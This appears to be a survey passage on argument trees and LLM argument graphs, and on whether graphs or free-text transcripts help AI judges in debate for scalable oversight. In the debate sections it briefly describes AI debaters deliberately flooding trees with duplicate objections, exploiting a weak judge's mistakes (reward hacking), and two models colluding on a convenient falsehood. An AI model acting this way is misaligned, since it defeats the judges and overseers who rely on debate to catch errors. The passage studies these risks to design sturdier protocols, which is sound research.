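A claim in a tree has only one parent, so anyone who wants to use it twice has to copy it. In the patch dispute, the critic uses E, that the payment module imports a changed file, to attack D. E is also a reason to doubt B, since renaming a variable can break a module that imports the file. Suppose the critic copies E beneath B, and the defender answers the original with a new claim, F:

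```
R: "the software patch is safe to deploy"
├── A attacks R: "it alters the login check"
│   └── B attacks A: "the edit only renames a variable"
│       └── copy of E attacks B: "payments imports a file that the patch changes"
└── C attacks R: "the payment module is untested"
    └── D attacks C: "the patch does not touch payments"
        └── E attacks D: "payments imports a file that the patch changes"
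            └── F attacks E: "payments no longer imports that file"
```

F defeats E, so D stands and C falls. But nobody has answered the copy of E, so it defeats B, A stands, and R is out. If E were a single node attacking both B and D, F would defeat it in both places and R would be in. The defender loses only because F answers E in only one branch. Copies also distort numerical scores, because each one counts as separate evidence.

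People create copies by accident too. A user can add a claim with only its parent open, but has to search the tree to find out whether someone has already made the same point, perhaps in other words or on another branch. This search takes longer as the tree grows, while adding a claim stays just as easy.

Deep claims probably get less attention than those near the thesis. Kialo shows a claim with its direct replies, so readers need several clicks to reach the fifth level. A reader who stays near the top can see a false pro without seeing the con that refutes it one level down. Thieyre and colleagues found that 51% of votes went to claims at most three levels deep. This is weak evidence of neglect, though, because half of the debates have at most five levels and the researchers don't report how many claims are near the top.

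Kialo also doesn't calculate a verdict from the tree, so contributors can't tell which branch decides the question. In the original patch tree, R is out because nobody has answered E, but someone improving the answers to A has no way of knowing that this work doesn't change R's status.

### What an impact vote measures

One con in a Kialo debate about meat is that meat tastes delicious and gives many people pleasure. Thieyre and colleagues report that it received 185 votes, including 66 for the lowest impact (0) and 45 for the highest. A voter who chose 0 might dislike meat, or might love it and think that pleasure doesn't justify killing animals. Kialo records the same vote whether the voter doubts the claim or its relevance.

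*Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* (Young, Joglekar and colleagues, 2021) describes impact as a mixture of truth, persuasiveness and relevance to the parent claim. *Likes as Argument Strength for Online Debates* (Young, 2021) adds that people who upvote an argument may simply want others to accept it, whether or not it is true.

The mixture matters when researchers use votes as base scores. Thieyre and colleagues convert the five levels into numbers from 0 to 1 and average them, so the claim about taste gets 0.42. They give a default score of 0.5 to claims without votes, which make up at least half of all claims.

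### Reading only part of a tree

Few people read a debate with hundreds of claims to the end. The patch dispute shows how stopping early can mislead readers even when they correctly judge every claim they read. The table shows the results for someone who reads the original six claims in order and applies the in/out rule after each one. The last column is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of claims that win in both the partial and the full tree divided by the number that win in at least one.

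| Claims read so far | Apparent winners | Overlap with the full result |
|---|---|---|
| R | R | 0 |
| R, A | A | 0 |
| R, A, B | R, B | 0.25 |
| R, A, B, C | B, C | 0.67 |
| R, A, B, C, D | R, B, D | 0.20 |
| All six | B, C, E | 1 |

Reading one more claim can therefore make a reader's view of the debate less accurate. Someone who stops just before E has read five-sixths of the debate but reaches the wrong verdict on R.

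Young and colleagues ran this calculation on 4,365 Kialo trees from data collected up to March 2019. After five claims, the median overlap was 0.15 for someone who read the oldest claims first and jumped between branches. It was 0.19 for someone who also started with the oldest but finished each branch before starting another, and 0.20 for someone who followed the best-rated replies down each branch.

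These figures exaggerate how badly readers misjudge a debate. The trees had about 29 claims on average, and if 15 of those win, a reader who has seen five can't score above one-third. Many trees were also only fragments of debates. Young and colleagues removed empty claims and replies dated earlier than the claims they answered, which split 1,056 debates into 49,040 pieces, and they analysed only the pieces with at least ten claims. Averaged over every possible stopping point, the median overlap was 0.39 for the worst reading order and 0.45 for the best, so the order made a modest difference.

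The rule for support has a larger effect. Young and colleagues, like Boschi and colleagues, let a claim stand only if all its attackers fall and all its supporters stand. Boschi and colleagues work out what this implies. Let q be the share of replies that are supports, and p the chance that a reply stands. The chance that a single reply does its target no harm is:

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

When supports and attacks are equally common, q is 1/2 and this comes to 1/2 whatever p is. A claim with k replies therefore stands with probability 1/2ᵏ. The top claims in Young and colleagues' trees had about seven direct replies on average, and a claim with seven would stand less than 1% of the time. The more replies a thesis gets, the more likely it is to lose, even if half of them support it. Boschi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strict for informal debate, but defend it as a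 sceptical stance for places where readers have little reason to trust each other.

Thieyre and colleagues used gradual formulas instead, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, and looked only at the scores of the thesis and its direct replies. The best strategy was to read level by level, alternating between the highest-rated pros and cons. In the median debate, this ranked these claims correctly after 17% to 50% of the tree had been read, depending on the formula. Reading the oldest claims first did worse, partly because early claims tended to favour the thesis. They suspect that people who start debates tend to add arguments for their own side.

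This result is more encouraging, but it depends on formulas that give deep claims very little weight. In a chain of attacks where every claim starts at 0.5, the fifth reply changes the top claim's score by 0.016 under DF-QuAD and by about 0.001 under quadratic energy. Under the in/out rule, the same reply would reverse the verdict. A reader can safely skip the lower levels only if late replies are unlikely to be decisive, and in AI debate they are often decisive. When Thieyre and colleagues gave every claim equal weight, following branches to the end worked best, as Young and colleagues had assumed.

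### The work of keeping a tree in order

The 1,628 debates that Skitalinskaya and colleagues studied contained 210,222 revisions, or about 129 per debate. Clarifications, spelling or grammar corrections, and changes to links made up 92% of the labeled revisions. Two of the researchers compared 315 claims before and after a revision and judged that 93% had improved. Moderated editing therefore works well for wording, but the comparison doesn't show whether moderators find duplicates or put claims in the right branch.

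The Deliberatorium depended even more on moderators. Its designers wanted to deal with crowds that produce more ideas than anyone can manage, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. In December 2008, 200 students at the University of Naples tried a prototype in a debate about biofuels. Klein, Spada and Paulson later compared the system with an ordinary comment forum in a discussion of how to reform a national electoral law.

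That trial involved an online community of the Italian Democratic Party and had ten moderators. According to Participedia, the organisers contributed their time and had no other funding. A city or party could perhaps find ten trained people for one consultation, but not for every discussion its members want to have. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Deliberatorium* (2021) reports that thousands of people have used the system, at organisations including Intel, but lists it as inactive.

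### Remedies and how well they work

Jeuris (2018) reports in *Socratrees* that Kialo's users hardly used links, which would have solved the problem of copies. His own website, Socratrees, made people search for an existing statement before they could add a new one. It also stored a statement and its negation together, so that "global warming is man-made" and "global warming is not man-made" shared one set of arguments.

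In a six-week trial with 32 users, people posted 374 statements and used 45 of them, or 12%, more than once. Jeuris wrote 246 of the statements himself, and the trial had no comparison site without the search step, so it can't show how much the design helped. He also found that statements can be reused only if they make sense on their own. For example, "Wind turbines are more effective" means one thing in a discussion of solar panels and another in a discussion of nuclear power.

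Socratrees also let users vote on a statement's relevance separately from its truth, and argue about whether it supported or opposed its parent statement. The claim about the taste of meat could then score high on truth but low on relevance.

*Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019) describes D-BAS, a discussion system whose users vote on proposals to merge duplicate arguments or to split or edit an argument. A side wins when it has five votes or leads by three. Voting spreads this work among more people, but a small organised group could merge an inconvenient objection into a weaker one.

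Language models could do some of the checking. *Argument Collapse* (2026) used a model to compare pairs of arguments from the same debate and label them equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand to check the scheme. All the arguments came from essays, and trees add a difficulty because the same sentence can make different points under different parents. Checking every pair in Kialo's largest debate would take about 6.3 million comparisons, but checking claims as people post them would take at most 3,538 for each new claim.

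A misplaced claim is harder to detect than a duplicate, because a program has to consider every place the claim could go. In the closest test of automatic help, which was about wording, Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth trained several models to tell claims that needed revision from finished ones. The best model was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models date from before 2023, so newer ones might do better.

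None of this helps with contributions that don't fit the pro-and-con format. In a discussion of *Kialo* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the most valuable remarks clarify a question or make it irrelevant, and that a site made of pros and cons will never attract them. Someone replying for the site pointed to debates with several theses and to the comments that users can attach to claims. Users can put such remarks in comments, but comments are outside the tree, so a rule that computes a verdict would ignore them.

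### What changes when AI systems write the tree

A claim on Kialo may go unanswered only because nobody read it. In AI debate, a side loses if it lets a damaging claim stand, so a debater who has turns left and doesn't answer probably has no good answer. If the protocol also keeps the debate on one branch, the judge can read all of it.

An AI debater can read even the largest Kialo tree before adding to it, so accidental duplicate claims should be rarer. But a losing debater has a reason to add duplicates on purpose. A critic that adds three objections per turn, against a defender that can answer only one, gains two unanswered objections every round. Kialo's moderators deal mostly with carelessness, and their methods might not work against a debater that deliberately makes the tree confusing.

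Debaters trained on crowd votes could pick up the votes' faults, such as favouring claims that impressed readers whether or not they were true. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a system that keeps a tree of the claims each side has made and uses it to plan replies. To estimate which replies matter most, its designers trained two models on Kialo's impact votes to predict which of three impact levels a claim would have. The models were right 67% of the time for supporting claims and 72% for rebuttals. In the version of the data that *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* describes, about 58% of the labelled claims are in the top category, so always guessing that category would do nearly as well on supporting claims.

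Besides capping the number of objections, a debate protocol could require debaters to cite an existing claim by number instead of restating it. A separate model could flag suspected copies. The debater who wrote a flagged claim should be able to contest the flag, because merging two objections that only look alike would remove one of them from the debate.

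## Language models that build and score argument graphs

Kialo depends on people to write the claims and vote on their impact. In some recent systems, a language model does both jobs, and a formula then computes the verdict. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), Freedman, Dejl and colleagues tested one of these systems on claim verification, which means deciding whether a statement is true or false.

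### From a claim to a verdict

The procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It may decline if it finds no convincing argument on one side. A deeper version does the same for each of those two arguments, which gives six arguments in all.
2. The model rates each argument from 0% to 100%, and the rating becomes the argument's base score.
3. The DF-QuAD formula computes the strength of the claim, and the system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

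The claim needs a base score too. Freedman and colleagues tried both a neutral 0.5 and the model's confidence in the claim.

One of their test claims is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The open model Mixtral rejected it, both when asked directly and when asked to reason step by step first (a method called chain of thought). In the argumentative version, Mixtral wrote a supporting argument that Kepler's works were once controversial and rated it 0.85. Its opposing argument, which it rated 0.70, began by mentioning a lack of access to precise historical records. The claim ended with a strength of 0.75, so the system accepted it. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim's base score was about 0.7:

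0.7 + (1 − 0.7) × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.745

The two arguments made little difference because Mixtral's confidence in the claim was already above the cut-off. From a base score of 0.5, the claim's score would have risen to 0.575.

When the claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the verdict depends only on which argument has the higher rating. Switching from DF-QuAD to quadratic energy left the accuracy of this version unchanged for every model and dataset. When the claim starts at 0.2, the supporting argument's rating must exceed the opposing argument's by more than 0.375 to reverse the verdict.

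### Accuracy with models from 2024

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on three sets of 500 claims. Half the claims in each set were true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. The table gives the average accuracy of the seven models.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
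|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence in the claim, without arguments | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Two arguments, model rates the claim | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Six arguments, model rates the claim | 73% | 65% | 58% |

On average, having a model add two arguments, rather than relying on its bare confidence in a claim, raised accuracy by about one point on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim and lowered it by one point on MedClaim. Mixtral gained the most, going from 77% to 81% on TruthfulClaim. Chain of thought beat the two-argument version in 17 of 22 comparisons, usually by a few points. On MedClaim, for example, the larger GPT-4o scored 85% with chain of thought and 83% with arguments.

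The wording of the prompts affected accuracy more than the arguments did. In pilot tests with two models, average accuracy ranged from 59% to 68% depending on which prompts the researchers used to generate and rate the arguments. Current models would probably write and rate arguments better, but they would also answer more accurately when asked directly.

### Ratings as base scores

The rating prompt uses one number for both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim, so a low rating could mean the argument is false or irrelevant, as with Kialo's impact votes.

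*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* compares these ratings with three more elaborate ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. Each has the model generate ten versions of a text, then measures how much the versions differ. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the versions by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The comparison covered 36 combinations of model, dataset, depth and starting score for the claim.

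Asking the model for a rating gave the highest accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ, which checks whether the versions imply or contradict one another, came first or tied for first in ten combinations. The eccentricity method did badly when the claim's starting score was 0.5. With Gemma 2, its accuracy was between 45% and 53%, no better than guessing.

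The paper suggests that the sampling methods have trouble with long, contentious texts, and that converting their results to a scale from 0 to 1 adds noise. They may also measure the wrong thing, since a model can give the same bad argument ten times. The experiments used small models and ran each combination only once. They show that asking for a rating works better than the alternatives, but not that the ratings are good. With GPT-4o mini's ratings and claims starting at 0.5, two arguments gave the right verdict on StrategyClaim only 65% of the time.

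*ART* (2026) avoids numerical ratings. A judge model compares arguments in pairs, and their strengths come from the results of these contests.

### Arguments from several models

In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small open models each write up to three arguments about a claim, choosing how many to write and whether they support or oppose it. The program joins the three trees at the claim, and a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rates every argument. DF-QuAD then computes the verdict. The table shows accuracy with one level of arguments.

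| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

Having GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by about 13 points on average across all versions of MArgE, so most of the system's success comes from GPT-4o mini's own rating of the claim. Compared with using GPT-4o mini alone, adding the small models' arguments raised accuracy on TruthfulClaim, barely changed it on StrategyClaim and lowered it on MedClaim. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked medical knowledge.

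Merging arguments with similar meanings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Repetition may do less harm here than in a debate, because three models that make the same point independently provide some evidence for it.

Ng and colleagues compared MArgE with free-text debates in which one small model defended the correct verdict, another opposed it, and GPT-4o mini judged. When Llama and Phi debated claims from TruthfulClaim, accuracy ranged from 59% to 84%, depending on which side each model took and which went first. MArgE scored about 82% with the same two models. Debate accuracy was highest when Llama, the stronger model on these claims, defended the correct verdict, but assigning sides that way in practice would require already knowing the answer.

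### Arguments from retrieved documents

*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from documents instead of asking a model to write them. A search program finds five or ten passages about a claim. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, then labels pairs of passages the same way. ArgRAG gives every argument a starting strength of 0.5 and computes the final strengths with quadratic energy semantics. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, it answers without them.

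Zhu and colleagues tested the system on public health claims, with passages from Wikipedia, and on claims by US presidential candidates, with passages from Reddit. The table shows accuracy with GPT-4.1 mini and ten passages.

| Method | Health claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Passages added to the prompt | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

These gains are much larger than those of Freedman and colleagues. Conflicting or irrelevant passages lowered accuracy when the model read them all together, but labelling them one by one and combining the labels with a formula made them useful. With the older GPT-3.5, though, ArgRAG beat the model without passages by only about one point on the health claims.

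ArgRAG gives a careful study and a joke on Reddit the same starting score of 0.5. Using the search program's relevance scores instead made the results worse. Passages that agree also strengthen each other, because ArgRAG draws support links in both directions. Two passages that repeat the same rumour would each rise to about 0.65 if nothing attacked them.

ArgCheck also works with evidence, but a language model gives the final verdict. Han and colleagues, who compared several of these systems with direct judging, describe a similar system called Qlt-Arg. It treats each piece of retrieved evidence as an argument and has a model mark which pieces contradict each other. When two pieces conflict, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other, so a laboratory report would attack a less credible blog post that contradicts it. The program then computes the grounded extension and gives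 the final model a list of the accepted evidence.

The final model also receives the rejected evidence and all the credibility scores, so the grounded extension can influence its answer but does not determine it. A user can check why the program rejected the blog post but can't be sure that the rejection affected the answer.

### A computed verdict and a judge's verdict

*ARGORA* handles questions with several possible answers. Three copies of a model act as experts, and each proposes an answer. The experts then add arguments for and against the proposals, while a coordinating model sets the base scores. Each proposal has its own tree, and the proposal with the highest final strength wins.

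On seven benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, the computed verdict scored from 0.9 points below to 5.8 points above a majority vote of three independent answers from a similar prompt. When the experts disagreed, the graph corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven benchmarks.

The coordinating model also acts as a judge. It reads the proposals and a shortened transcript, without the graph or its scores, and states its confidence in each answer. If its preferred answer differs from the graph's and its confidence is sufficiently higher, the program looks for a single link whose removal would change the graph's answer to the judge's. The program removes the link only if doing so brings the graph closer to the judge's view without changing the other strengths too much. With DF-QuAD, this step changed accuracy by at most half a point on any benchmark.

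The rule has a drawback for anyone who wants to know why an answer won. The program removes the link because the judge disagreed with the verdict, not because anyone found a fault in the argument. The judge's opinion also isn't independent of the graph, since the same model set the base scores.

### Disputing a single argument

The main benefit Freedman and colleagues claim is that users can see the scores that determine the verdict. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but anyone can repeat the DF-QuAD calculation. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had scored a fallacious opposing argument at 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". *ArgLLM-App* (2026) turns the method into an interactive tool.

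Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two passages support a claim, one opposes it, and the system accepts the claim. After looking at the studies behind the passages, a user might lower the base score of one supporting passage to 0.1 and raise that of the opposing passage to 0.9. The final strengths are then 0.09 and 0.5 for the supporting passages and 0.89 for the opposing one. The claim's energy is 0.09 + 0.5 − 0.89 = −0.30, which lowers its strength to 0.46, so the system rejects it.

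ARGORA identifies which argument mattered most by removing one link at a time and recomputing the result. In the patch dispute, with every base score at 0.5, removing C's attack on R (that the payment module is untested) would raise R from 0.234 to 0.375, while removing A's attack (that the patch alters the login check) would raise it to 0.313.

The graph faithfully shows how ratings of 0.85 and 0.70 lead to acceptance of the claim about Kepler, but not why Mixtral gave those ratings or whether they are right. Mixtral rated one argument 0.70 even though it relied on a lack of access to records, which is hardly evidence that a ban never happened. When the same model writes the arguments and assigns all the scores, its errors are also likely to favor the same conclusion. A model that has learned a common misconception can write a persuasive argument for it, rate that argument highly and give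 the claim a high starting score. Using a different model for the ratings, as MArgE does, reduces this problem only if that model hasn't learned the same misconception.

Users can also make a verdict worse by lowering the score of a sound argument. Freedman and colleagues, Ng and colleagues, and *ARGORA* all leave tests with human users to future work, so their results don't show how often people would find the real mistake.

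A later paper from Freedman's group, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, uses the formula to guide the model's training, which is meant to improve the inputs. It also allows an "uncertain" verdict, which would suit claims where neither side has good evidence.

### One model writing both sides

In Freedman and colleagues' system, the same model writes the arguments for and against a claim and isn't rewarded for either side winning. The deeper version generates one attack on each argument, but the model isn't rewarded for finding the most damaging one, and any objection it doesn't generate is missing from the graph.

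AI debate gives each side a reason to search for the other's mistakes. The debaters' instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* make winning the main objective, forbid conceding, and require each debater to point out flaws in its opponent's arguments and answer criticism of its own. This pressure can expose errors that a single model would overlook, but it also rewards evading criticism and flooding the debate with arguments, tactics that gain nothing for a model writing both sides.

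MArgE has a stronger model rate arguments written by small models, whereas in debate for scalable oversight the judge is supposed to know less than the debaters. A test closer to debate would have strong models argue for opposite verdicts and a weaker model rate each argument.

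## Argument graphs or free-text transcripts for AI judges

Han and colleagues have run the closest test so far of whether an AI judge does better with text or with an argument graph. They used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about how real debates, online discussions and court cases turned out. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each transcript and wrote new arguments from the viewpoints of selected speakers. At depth one, it wrote one argument per speaker, for or against the outcome. At depth two, it added a supporting and an attacking argument per speaker, each aimed at a depth-one argument. With eight speakers, the tree would have 25 nodes, including the root.

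Han and colleagues then reached verdicts from the same arguments in three ways. A text judge (DeepSeek again) received the wording of the arguments. A graph judge also received the links, scores for the arguments and links, and a prior (an estimate of the answer made without the new arguments). The third method applied the DF-QuAD formula to the graph, with the prior as the root's base score. The prior came from Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

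| Method | Depth one | Depth two |
|---|---|---|
| Text judge | 75.07% | 73.92% |
| Graph judge | 74.84% | 75.07% |
| Formula | 78.32% | 78.41% |
| Freedman and colleagues' method | 65.69% | 64.64% |

With no added arguments, DeepSeek scored 74.38% and Decider scored 76.99%.

The graph judge got 25 more questions right than the text judge at depth two and five fewer at depth one. The gain at depth two may not come from the graph, because only the graph judge had the prior. The graph judge also scored about two points lower than Decider did alone, without the arguments.

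Much of the formula's lead depends on the prior too. With a neutral prior of 0.5, the formula did slightly worse than the graph judge. With DeepSeek's own estimate as the prior, it scored 75.30%, less than a point above DeepSeek's direct answers. Freedman and colleagues' method also started from 0.5 here, which partly explains its low score.

The full formula got 31 more questions right than Decider alone, and 22 of those were US Supreme Court cases. On the Supreme Court cases, a majority vote of five DeepSeek answers was more accurate than the formula (83.6% against 81.0%). The formula helped most when Decider's confidence was low. When that confidence was at least 80%, the formula corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

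### Winning an argument and being right

Most of these labels record who won or who was persuasive. One dataset records whether a reply changed the mind of the person who started an online discussion, another records which side of a public debate gained more audience support, and two more record which side won a debate. Even for the court cases and the Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, the label is what a group decided. A method could therefore score well by recognising persuasive arguments, including false ones.

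Han and colleagues also tested fact verification, where the labels do record whether a claim is true or which answer is correct. The table shows accuracy with ten retrieved passages per question. ArgRAG and the weighted formula both compute the verdict from a graph. Qlt-Arg, in the last row, also gives DeepSeek the credibility scores and the list of accepted passages.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
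|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reads the passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Weighted formula | 69.51% | 76.38% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek also sees the graph's result | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |

The computed verdicts were less accurate than DeepSeek's plain reading in five of the six comparisons. This result reverses the pattern in the debates and conflicts with the large gains that ArgRAG's designers reported with other models and datasets.

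Showing DeepSeek the graph's result helped on only one of three datasets, CONFACT. Even there, the list of accepted passages lowered accuracy to 76.72% when DeepSeek saw it without the credibility scores. The list usually added no information, because grounded semantics accepted every passage for 73% to 94% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

The graph did help, for example, when the question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A news headline described a burn, but according to the article beneath it, vomiting had torn the esophagus. In the graph, the more credible article text defeated the headline, and DeepSeek changed its answer from "yes" to the correct "no".

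### How much structure models find in a transcript

A graph is less useful to a judge who can already work out the structure from the text. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can do this. The researchers turned argument graphs into plain numbered dialogues, one set from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men* and the other from 19 short debates on an online encyclopedia of arguments. Four models ranked the arguments in each dialogue by strength, and the researchers compared the rankings with those of QuAD, an older relative of DF-QuAD, which used the graph.

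The average correlation on the short debates was 0.11 with a simple prompt, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. With the worked examples, the correlation was 0.33 for the play's first act, which has 39 arguments, 0.28 for the second, which has 33, and 0.43 for the third, which has 11.

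Sanayei and colleagues also reordered the arguments without changing the links between them. Llama 3 70B's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The models therefore seem to rely on the flow of conversation to work out which argument responds to which, and a debate that jumps between branches disrupts that flow.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, so current models would probably recover more of the structure. The results also depend on the formula used for comparison, QuAD, which gave every argument a starting strength of 0.5. A model that correctly spotted a foolish argument could therefore score lower for ranking it low. The correlation of 0.46 measures agreement with this one formula, and people don't reliably follow such formulas either.

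*GRASP* measured whether judges agree. Six models ranked the arguments in debates directly from the full text. They then scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and a formula turned those scores into a ranking. Agreement between models, measured on a similar scale, was 0.31 to 0.34 from the text and about 0.62 with the formula. One argument, in favour of requiring warrants for police searches, came anywhere from 5th to 20th in the direct rankings, but with the formula it came first for five models and second for the sixth.

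Judges can agree and still be wrong, and *GRASP* does not claim to measure truth. The models agreed less about which attacks exist. In one debate, some models gave a positive attack score to at least 95% of the pairs, while others did so for 50% to 65%. A gradual formula can tolerate small differences of this kind, but under the in/out rule a single extra attack can reverse the verdict. The *GRASP* method also takes a lot of computation, because a debate with 20 arguments has 380 ordered pairs to score.

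Judges can rank arguments similarly but use the rating scale differently. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 debate speeches, on a scale from 1 to 5, with human ratings. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 about 1.5 on average, almost two points less than people did. If a protocol uses an AI judge's ratings as base scores, a claim could fall below the cut-off only because that judge marks harshly.

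### What free-text debate achieves in 2026

Most experiments on AI debate still use free text, and their results are the baseline that argument graphs need to improve on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model called the proposer solves a programming or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. The experiment compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

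Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no significant difference in the other two. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

In the three pairings that benefited, the judge did its own reasoning in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one of the other two, that share fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% once a critic joined, because the judge summarised the critic's objection and treated it as testimony instead of checking it. A graph could make this worse if the judge takes a link labelled "attack" as proof that the attack succeeds, or better if the protocol makes the judge check one claim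 at a time.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening speech. In the pairings that benefited, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. *MADRAG* (2026), which uses a debate between an advocate and a sceptic to mark essays, found that a second round made the judge's marks much less accurate. If one answer and one critique are enough, an argument graph would have little structure to show.

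Longer exchanges may still help very weak judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With an even weaker judge, the trained model exploited the judge's mistakes sooner, but adding a round in which the first debater replied to the critic offset this.

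In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words per critique solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain its points. Capping the number of claims in a graph might be a less restrictive way to control length, though a debater could still pack several points into one node.

People and AI judges also respond differently to the same kind of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each, one arguing for a true statement about a scientific or technological development and the other for a false one. Before reading a debate, people chose the true statement 41.3% of the time, which was below chance partly because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic. Afterwards they chose it 57.6% of the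 time, only modestly better than guessing. Consultancy produced no improvement. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among AI judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3% to 78.9% wasn't statistically significant. Since the same debate format can help one judge and mislead another, a graph that helps people may not help a weak model.

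### Narrowing a debate to one disputed point

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of free-text exchange in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two strong models that disagree about a question look for the crux, which is the premise, inference or smaller question that their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. If they still disagree after five turns, a weaker judge chooses between their answers.

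The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent cases | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trust the better model of each pair | 64.6% |

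Debate did worse than showing the judge two independent cases, so the back-and-forth did not help these judges. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 settings, but the judge contributed little to this result. The two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When the two models agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost never caught it.

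Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, whereas AI debate is supposed to work even if one side is lying. Two models that had learned to agree on a convenient falsehood would easily get it past this judge. In disagreement resolution, unlike in debate, the models looked for a crux and were also free to change their minds, so comparing the two methods can't show how much the crux itself helped. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

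An adversarial debate could use the search for a crux without requiring the debaters to agree or concede anything. In the patch dispute, the verdict depends on E's attack on D and C's attack on R, so a program could direct the judge to consider whether the payment module imports a changed file and whether it matters that the module is untested. This would require an accurate graph.

### What each format leaves out

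A debater can bury an unanswered objection in a transcript under several paragraphs about something else. An argument graph shows that objection as a node with nothing attacking it, which a program can find immediately. A judge can also check one link without rereading the whole debate, and the short claims in a graph leave less room for rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. A graph helps with this by making the objection easier to see, but the judge still has to understand why it matters.

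But short claims can leave out important details. Suppose the critic in the patch dispute said, "The payment module imports a file that the patch changes, though I haven't checked whether it uses the part that changed." The node for E contains only the first half of that sentence. A judge who reads the graph would probably take E as a strong answer to the claim that the patch doesn't touch payments, while one who reads the transcript would see that the critic doesn't know whether the change affects payments.

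The transcript also shows the order of the speeches, so a judge can tell whether a debater had a chance to reply. E has no attacker in the graph because the debate ended, and a judge should treat that differently from an objection that the defender ignored for three turns. A transcript preserves changes of position too. If a debater first says that a file is unused and later says that it is rarely used, someone who draws the graph may merge the two statements into one node and hide the fact that the debater weakened the claim.

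### Errors and manipulation in the graph

A judge who sees only the graph inherits every mistake in it, including the errors in identifying relations that *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) warns about. If a debater drew the graph, the mistakes will probably favour that debater.

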